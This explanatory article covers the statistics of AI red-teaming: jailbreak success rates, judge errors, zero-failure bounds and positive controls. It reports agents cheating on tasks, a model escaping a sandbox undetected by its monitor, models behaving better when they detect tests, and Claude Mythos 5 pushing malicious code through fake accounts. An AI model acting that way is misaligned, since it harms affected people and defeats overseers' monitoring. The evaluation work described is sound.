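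Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made a harmful response less likely for many requests, but for others they raised the chance from almost nothing to a small amount, and 49 tries were often enough to get a harmful response to those.

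Attack success rates can't be compared if they allow different numbers of tries per request. Suppose one chatbot always gives a harmful answer to 20 requests out of 100 and never to the other 80, while a second has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request. Both have a success rate of 20% for a single response. If an attacker tries each request 49 times and one harmful answer counts as a success, the first chatbot's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%. The single-response rate is the right measure for a patient who asks once, and the best-of-49 rate is right for an attacker who has time to keep trying.

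Jailbreak studies also tend not to measure how often plain requests succeed when they are repeated. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts at each request, and compared them with plain requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the plain requests had a success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak had 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature and reached 0.83. They used a slightly different judge, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is not exact, but repeated attempts could account for most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage. Many of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model, lower than the repeated plain requests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may resist plain repetition better.

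Readers often can't check for this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Nobody can correct the figures unless the testers kept a record of every attempt.

### Test prompts that break no rule

The requests in a test may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them when first asked plainly, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates this high suggest that either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

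Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political category, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests behind that figure would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that refused only the one clear violation would have had an attack success rate of 90%.

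Using the same prompts on both systems does not solve this problem. If the hospital's 200 goals included getting the chatbot to state the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, a chatbot that refused would score as safer than a more useful one that gave the correct dose.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge, like a membership inference attack, has a true positive rate (TPR), here the share of harmful answers that it counts as successes for the attacker, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers that it counts as successes. Let a be the true attack success rate. The judge counts TPR × a of the answers correctly and FPR × (1 − a) wrongly, so on average the test reports:

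expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but its mistakes differ between the systems, so the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. The table shows what these figures imply for 1,000 answers from each system.

| | System A | System B |
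|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers counted as successes | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless answers counted as successes | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

A larger test would make the false gap look more certain. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because that accuracy is the same for both systems.

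Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of giving safe answers, which both of their judges often mistook for harmful ones. The judges rarely made that mistake with other models. The choice of judge also changed which of two other models had the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a language model judge gave them 64% and 36%.

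A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may confuse the target model into writing something that sounds harmful but is made up. A judge that counts such answers as successes will overrate these jailbreaks.

If testers know the judge's two error rates for each system, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

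This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers from each system by hand. They also need to agree on what counts as harmful, but Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 agreed only moderately, even with just two options.

False positives matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the hospital chatbot's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The reported rate will be about 5.9%. If the hospital then fixed every harmful answer, the reported rate would fall only to 5%, and the staff might think the fix had hardly worked.

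### Testers and their instructions

A test's result also depends on who carries it out. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes the results of a red-teaming competition held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 2.8% succeeded. But only 1,179 participants, or 26%, had any success. A company that picked five participants at random would have a 22% chance of getting five who never broke a model. Some of the participants who never succeeded may have tried only briefly, so the figures may reflect effort as well as skill.

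Whether attack success rates can be compared also depends on the instructions testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 relying on people and 190 on software. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named one risk and set out criteria for it, while others only asked testers to make the AI behave badly. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks.

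To measure the effect of instructions, the researchers took five real sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic and Meta had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran them against five open models. This produced 22,500 responses, of which 20,812 remained after the researchers removed faulty ones.

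| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks or harms | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The evidence on detail is the most trustworthy because the researchers varied detail deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets, which also differed in other ways that could explain the gaps. The effect of detail was small on average but large in some cases. On one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions covered physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they specified a narrower harm, apparently because the model is better defended against explicit requests for the worst harms.

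Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Two companies that tested the same model for different harms could therefore report rates that differ nearly as much as if they had tested different models. The estimates rest on only three kinds of harm and five models, but the main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or as the target. They did not test people, who may react to instructions differently.

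They advise testers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them where the text could help an attacker. The hospital could ask both companies for this before comparing 15% with 30%.

### A public ranking

A ranking by an outside tester avoids some of these problems, because one organisation runs the same tests on every model. Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The hospital might look there for a model to build its chatbot on, and would find results such as these, where lower is better:

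| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds. The last column involves no attacker and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The columns are therefore not comparable with one another, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse and 0.8% for cheating do not show that it is more prone to chemical misuse.

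The chemical column counts successes the same way for every model, so its rates can be compared for attackers who try once. The comparison may not hold for attackers who keep trying, because an average per attempt doesn't show whether successes are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. If every request had the same chance of success, 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra 51% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 95% of the time. But if the successful attacks on Gemini 4 Neon all came from a few requests that always worked, 50 attempts would still succeed on only 5.7% of requests, and it would be the safer of the two against a persistent attacker.

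Validity depends largely on the judge. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on chemical misuse is 0.9 percentage points, and a judge that wrongly flagged one more harmless answer in every hundred from Sol would produce a gap of about that size. The gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is harder to attribute to judge error. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This prevents developers from training their models to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the items as Chouldechova and colleagues checked the political requests.

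Reward hacking scores depend on the choice of scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from just two scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, the worst score in the ranking, is much firmer evidence, because a model would have to cheat in at least 16 scenarios to reach it.

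The hospital should not compare these results with figures from elsewhere. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Gray Swan's tests, in which GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1%, used different tasks and rules, so the two figures do not show that the newer model cheats less than a tenth as often.

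Some rankings use measures other than attack success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. This measure is closer to what Microsoft's red team wants to know, which is whether an attack costs more than it is worth. A model with a low success rate per attempt could still be cheap to jailbreak if software can make thousands of attempts for a few dollars.

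These figures don't measure how serious a success is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. The proposal is modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Two models with the same attack success rate could then have jailbreaks with very different grades.

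### Comparisons that pass

Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to all red teaming. A team that only wants to find examples of failure does not need comparable rates. When an organisation does need to compare rates, the easiest comparison is usually of the same system before and after a fix.

Suppose the hospital's red team meets 30 of its 200 goals, the developers fix the chatbot, and the team then meets 12 of the same 200. In both rounds, the testers have the same access and time and make one attempt at each goal. A pharmacist judges all 400 answers without knowing which version produced them. The two success rates can be compared because they have the same target quantity and the judge has no reason to treat the versions differently. The hospital can also compare the results goal by goal. Suppose 20 goals went from success to failure and two went the other way. If the fix had made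 no difference, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about one in 8,000.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions: one that did not mention cheating, one that forbade it, and one that listed banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Auditors examined each of the 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. Each set of instructions was tested in 506 runs, so this is good evidence that the strict instructions reduced cheating overall. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so some of those increases could easily be chance.

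The same article is less convincing when it compares its results with earlier audits. It contrasts its finding that 37.1% of passes involved cheating with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs, but 37.1% is a share of passing runs, not of all runs. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average and solved 26.1% without cheating, so passes obtained by cheating made up 15.4% of all runs. That is still far more than 0.3%, but less than half of 37.1%. The two audits may also have covered different models.

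A fix can change the kind of failure as well as the number. In Dreadnode's study, cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure. If the auditors had been better at spotting web searches than probing, they would have overstated the improvement. A judge's accuracy therefore needs to be checked both before and after the fix. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its automated cheating monitor on cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. It still treats its results as lower bounds.

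The hospital's team should also write new prompts for the repaired chatbot. If the testers reused prompts they had developed by attacking the old version, only the old version would have faced attacks tailored to it. Chouldechova and colleagues treat tailored attacks and attacks carried over from another model as different conditions, with different target quantities. The developers should not see the 200 goals, because they could block those goals and leave similar ones open. The pharmacist should also read the chatbot's answers to some ordinary patient questions, since a chatbot that refused to discuss blood thinners at all would have a lower attack success rate but be less useful to the people who take them.

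## What a test that finds no failures shows

Suppose a red team attacks the hospital's chatbot 520 times and never gets a dangerous answer. People who use attack results to estimate risk would say this puts an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails. Security researchers would say it proves little, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Which view is closer to the truth depends mostly on how rare the failure is and how likely the test was to find it.

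### The upper bound from zero failures

If every trial has the same probability p of producing a failure, and no trial affects another, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 trials. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer, 0.58%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 journal article called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

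A failure rate below the bound can still produce many failures. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 trials would give about ten dangerous answers if attackers made 10,000 similar attempts, and it would pass a test of 520 trials 59% of the time.

The chance that the chatbot's failure rate is below 0.57% depends partly on how likely the hospital thought failures were before the test, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95%.

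### How much a clean result should change a belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test that finds no failures should shift an organisation's belief about risk. Kaur compares the hypothesis that risk is elevated, under which the system fails at a rate p₁, with the hypothesis that risk is acceptable, under which it fails at a lower rate p₀. Kaur usually sets p₀ at half of p₁ because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim.

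The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

The hospital takes its odds before the test that risk is elevated and multiplies them by the ratio Λ to get its odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that risk is acceptable.

Suppose the hospital initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and all 520 trials are clean. If the two failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, and the probability of elevated risk falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%, so the same clean result is weaker evidence when failures are rarer.

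Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen Λ:

n ≥ ln Λ / ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) ≈ −ln Λ / (p₁ − p₀)

To reduce the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 10, the hospital would need 458 trials without a failure if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 4,602 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur also uses a simpler standard that needs only one failure rate. It limits the chance of false reassurance, which occurs when a test finds no failures in a system that fails at that rate. The middle column below shows how many trials keep that chance below 5%.

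| Failure rate | Trials needed | Chance that 520 trials find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur examined eight public test collections. Seven have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to detect failures that happen once in 100 trials. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to detect failures that happen once in 1,000. These comparisons are based only on size. One of the eight, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, so finding no failures on either would be little evidence that a model doesn't give dangerous answers.

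How small Λ should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If L is the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm from delaying a safe one, and O is the odds before the test that risk is elevated, the hospital should release the chatbot only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O). With even odds and an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as a delay, Λ must be 0.01 or less. That requires 915 clean trials at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. If the odds were nine to one that risk was elevated, the hospital would need 1,351 clean trials at the 1 in 100 rate.

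### Clean results compared with single failures

Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials and an elevated failure rate of 1%, a clean result has about 1.4 times the weight of one failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour the safer hypothesis here. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average in 520 trials, so even one failure is fewer than expected.

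When failures are rare, one failure shifts the odds of elevated risk more than a clean result does. In a test of 520 trials with an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.54 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. At 1 in 100,000, one failure roughly doubles the odds and a clean result barely changes them. The two results shift the odds equally at a rate of about 1 in 750, and at higher rates the clean result shifts them more.

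Kaur agrees with the security researchers that a test that finds no failures provides little evidence about whether the chatbot can ever give a particular dangerous answer. But Kaur concludes that it can be good evidence that such answers are uncommon.

### Which results rest on assumptions

A reader with a calculator can check the upper bound, the table and the sample sizes, and Kaur claims no new mathematics. The upper bound assumes independent trials but nothing about how often the system fails. The other results depend on an assumed failure rate. For example, if the rate is 1 in 1,000, then 2,995 trials are needed, but the hospital cannot use the formula to find out whether that is the actual rate.

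Kaur took failure rates from the few published estimates and calls them defensible rather than authoritative. These rates matter most in the calculations that compare systems. If one system fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%. A test can therefore be large enough to put an upper limit on one chatbot's failure rate but far too small to show that it fails less often than a competitor.

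Kaur also assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the most anyone can afford. Under that limit, a test with no failures would cut the odds of elevated risk by less than half if the elevated rate was below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, only that organisations would need other evidence if one were. The limit may be too low for automated testing, which keeps getting cheaper. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities can also estimate lower failure rates than a count of failures can, because they use how close each answer came to being a failure.

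The number of trials needed also depends on what counts as a failure. If the hospital also counted near misses, such as advice about a blood thinner that leaves out the instruction to call a doctor, failures might happen once in 100 trials instead of once in 10,000, and a few hundred trials would be informative. But the hospital would then have to assume how often a near miss turns into a dangerous answer.

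### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A trial need not be a single prompt. It could be a campaign in which a skilled tester spends several days on the chatbot and changes tactics along the way. Kaur's formula still works, with two new probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the system is acceptable. For n clean campaigns:

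Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

The table starts from even odds.

| q₁ | q₀ | Clean campaigns | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 50% |

Consistent failure to break a system is stronger evidence that the system is acceptable when the red team rarely succeeds against acceptable systems. If one team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and another succeeds against 90% and 85%, a single campaign in which the first team finds no failures provides more evidence than five such campaigns by the second. The second team succeeds against almost every system, so its failure is surprising whether the chatbot is safe or not. Its judge might count harmless answers, such as the maximum dose of ibuprofen, as successful attacks, or the team might be able to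 get something mildly objectionable out of any chatbot. Testing the teams only on unsafe systems would not show this difference, because both succeed against 90% of them.

These figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real team, but they show why the security researchers' objection is weaker against some tests than others. If the elevated failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match one clean campaign by the first team.

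### Positive controls

To estimate q₁, the hospital needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. It could fine-tune a copy of the chatbot to give dangerous advice about blood thinners under certain conditions, then give the copy to several red teams without telling them which version they had. If nine out of ten teams found the fault, the estimate of q₁ would be 0.9, but with only ten campaigns the 95% interval would run from about 0.56 to almost 1. If q₁ were 0.56 and q₀ were 0.1, a clean campaign would only halve the odds that the real chatbot is unsafe.

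The hospital would also have to estimate q₀ by giving the teams a system that it already considers acceptable. Kaur thinks this is harder, because somebody must first establish that the system is acceptable. If the hospital can only put an upper limit on q₀, it can use that limit in the formula and get a cautious answer.

AI companies often build models that could serve as positive controls, but Kaur found that the companies almost never publish how often their tests succeed against these models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". To weigh this statement, a reader needs to know how many separate campaigns the testers ran and how often they find a critical jailbreak in a model that has one.

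The control also has to be as hard to break as the system under test. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the institute's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next. A team with only one hour would have succeeded on the older models but could easily have found nothing in the newer ones, even though the institute could still bypass every system it tested.

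Monitors need positive controls too, like the known cases of cheating that UK AISI used to check its detector. In later work, the institute asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the result for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The absence of alarms would therefore be fair evidence against complicated escapes from that sandbox but poor evidence against simple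 ones.

### Why a hundred linked messages are one trial

A tester who sends the chatbot 100 messages in an evening, basing each one on the reply to the last, has run one trial. The messages are not independent, because a wrong idea at the start can spoil all of them. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

The error can be large, because the upper bound is 3% after 100 clean trials but 95% after only one. If five testers each spent such an evening and none succeeded, the hospital could say with 95% confidence only that a campaign of this kind succeeds less than 45% of the time. Campaigns count as separate trials only if each starts from scratch, with a different tester (or, for software, a different random starting point) and without using anything learned in earlier ones.

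A small number of campaigns can still be strong evidence if a positive control has shown that such campaigns usually find the fault. Without that control, the hospital has only the upper bound.

### Related prompts

Fixed sets of prompts have a milder version of the same problem. Their writers often reword a limited number of templates many times, and a chatbot that handles one version of a template safely will probably handle the others safely.

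Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this number is an approximation and should not be used directly in the exact formula for the upper bound. Under a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, the bound is about 1.2%, twice the figure for independent prompts. If all the prompts in a family always gave the same result, the test would amount to 21 trials and the bound would be 13%.

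Kaur uses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, to show how hard published figures can be to interpret. Anthropic reported that four of the 328 prompts it tried led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20. That total would have been more useful than the number of prompts, because users receive individual responses.

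In a preliminary review of nine reports by AI companies, Kaur found exact counts of failures and trials for only one result, and no information about how strong the correlation was between related prompts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), presents a method for part of this problem. It distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of test items from its performance on all the similar items the set might have contained. The two need different margins of error, and some common calculations give invalid ones. Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation in results comes from the items. The 0.57% bound applies to all similar prompts, so it depends on how the testers chose the 520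 they used.

### Test prompts and real messages

Even a large number of independent prompts may not resemble what patients type. For example, 5% of the hospital's patients could write in Polish and all get dangerous advice from the chatbot. If the red team tested only in English, it could find no failures in a million trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would be close to zero for English messages, but the actual rate among patients would be at least 5%. Applying the bound to patients' messages requires an assumption about how they relate to the test prompts.

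Kaur measured how much such sets can differ by comparing the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the 400 in HarmBench, and 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur scored the similarity of the texts in two ways, by the words they share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning.

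| Measure | Similarity among test prompts | Similarity between test prompts and real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Meaning | 0.19 | 0.055 |

The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is expected, since both collections consist of harmful requests and most people ask chatbots about other things. Because the collections do not represent ordinary use, finding no failures on them is little evidence that a chatbot will not give a dangerous reply to a patient's innocent question.

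The comparison does not show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of messages from real attackers. Prompts written to imitate attackers could differ greatly from ordinary messages and still resemble hostile ones, as their designers intended. A chatbot may also respond differently to prompts with similar wording. Research cited by Kaur found that attackers could get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. A model that refuses every prompt in a public collection may have learned to recognise those prompts, and Kaur recommends testing reworded versions and new kinds of attack alongside the standard set.

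### Systems that recognise tests

The arithmetic also assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

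If a system behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, only the trials in which it suspects nothing help to measure its normal failure rate. If the hospital's chatbot suspected a test in 192 of 200 clean trials and behaved normally in the other eight, the upper bound on its normal failure rate would be 31% instead of 1.5%. More trials of the same kind would help very little, and they would not help at all if the chatbot recognised every test. A positive control would reveal the problem only if the control model also recognised tests. If it did not, Kaur notes, the measured q₁ would be too high for the real target.

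The 96% does not show that this worst case has happened, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's own investigation comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the company examined the model's internal activity in its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

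peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also on LessWrong, measured the size of the effect in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The model cheated in 7% of runs with that line and 34% without it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%.

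A difference that large would make a short test unreliable. If a model cheats 34% of the time in use but 7% of the time when it knows it is being tested, there is a 48% chance that ten test runs will all be clean. If it cheated 34% of the time in both settings, that chance would be under 2%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of a larger set of artificial traps, yet did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had flaws. We would expect this if the model recognises traps, although a single programming task is weak evidence.

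A model's recognition that it is being tested does not weaken evidence of failure in the same way. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can harm real people.

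Newer Claude models behaved better when testers replayed the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models' behaviour, or the models may have become better at noticing tests. The better results are evidence of safer behaviour in use if they came from training, but they mainly show that the test has stopped working if the models noticed it.

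## Whether membership inference measures leakage from large language models

Membership inference works well against many image classifiers but often does little better than guessing against large language models. The models may reveal little about individual training texts, or the attacks may be too weak to detect what they reveal. Which explanation is right seems to depend on the stage of training. In pretraining, a developer trains a model from scratch on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning, such as the hospital's, uses a much smaller collection.

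### Why language models are harder to attack

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tests five standard attacks on pretrained models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The attacks typically had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.5. The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random text from the training data (a member) higher than a random text from outside it (a non-member). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

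The size of the training set is part of the explanation. If the hospital fine-tunes its chatbot on 10,000 messages, each message makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. In a pretraining run on 50 million texts, each text's share is 5,000 times smaller. Developers also tend to pretrain on each text only about once, but they often make several passes over the data when fine-tuning.

Membership is also less clear-cut for web text than for photographs. Other sites may quote a news article at length, so a model can learn most of the article without training on the original page. An attack that flags the article as a member is then counted as wrong, even though it correctly detected that the model had learned the text.

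The strongest attacks are expensive. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, needs many reference models, and most researchers cannot afford to pretrain even one large model. Many researchers have therefore turned to attacks that need only the model under test. One of these, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words in a text, because a text the model has not seen is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

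### Test sets that gave away the answer

Several of these lower-compute attacks appeared to succeed at first. To test them, researchers needed texts that a model had trained on (members) and texts that it had not (non-members). Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers often sorted texts by date. A test set called WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023.

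*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that "blind" classifiers, which look only at the texts and don't use the language model, can tell members from non-members in datasets such as WikiMIA. At a false positive rate of 5% on WikiMIA, a classifier based on which words a text contained found 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack had found 43.2%. A simple rule that searched for dates found 52.3%.

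The blind classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined, including these:

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against one month | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
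| Captioned web images | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

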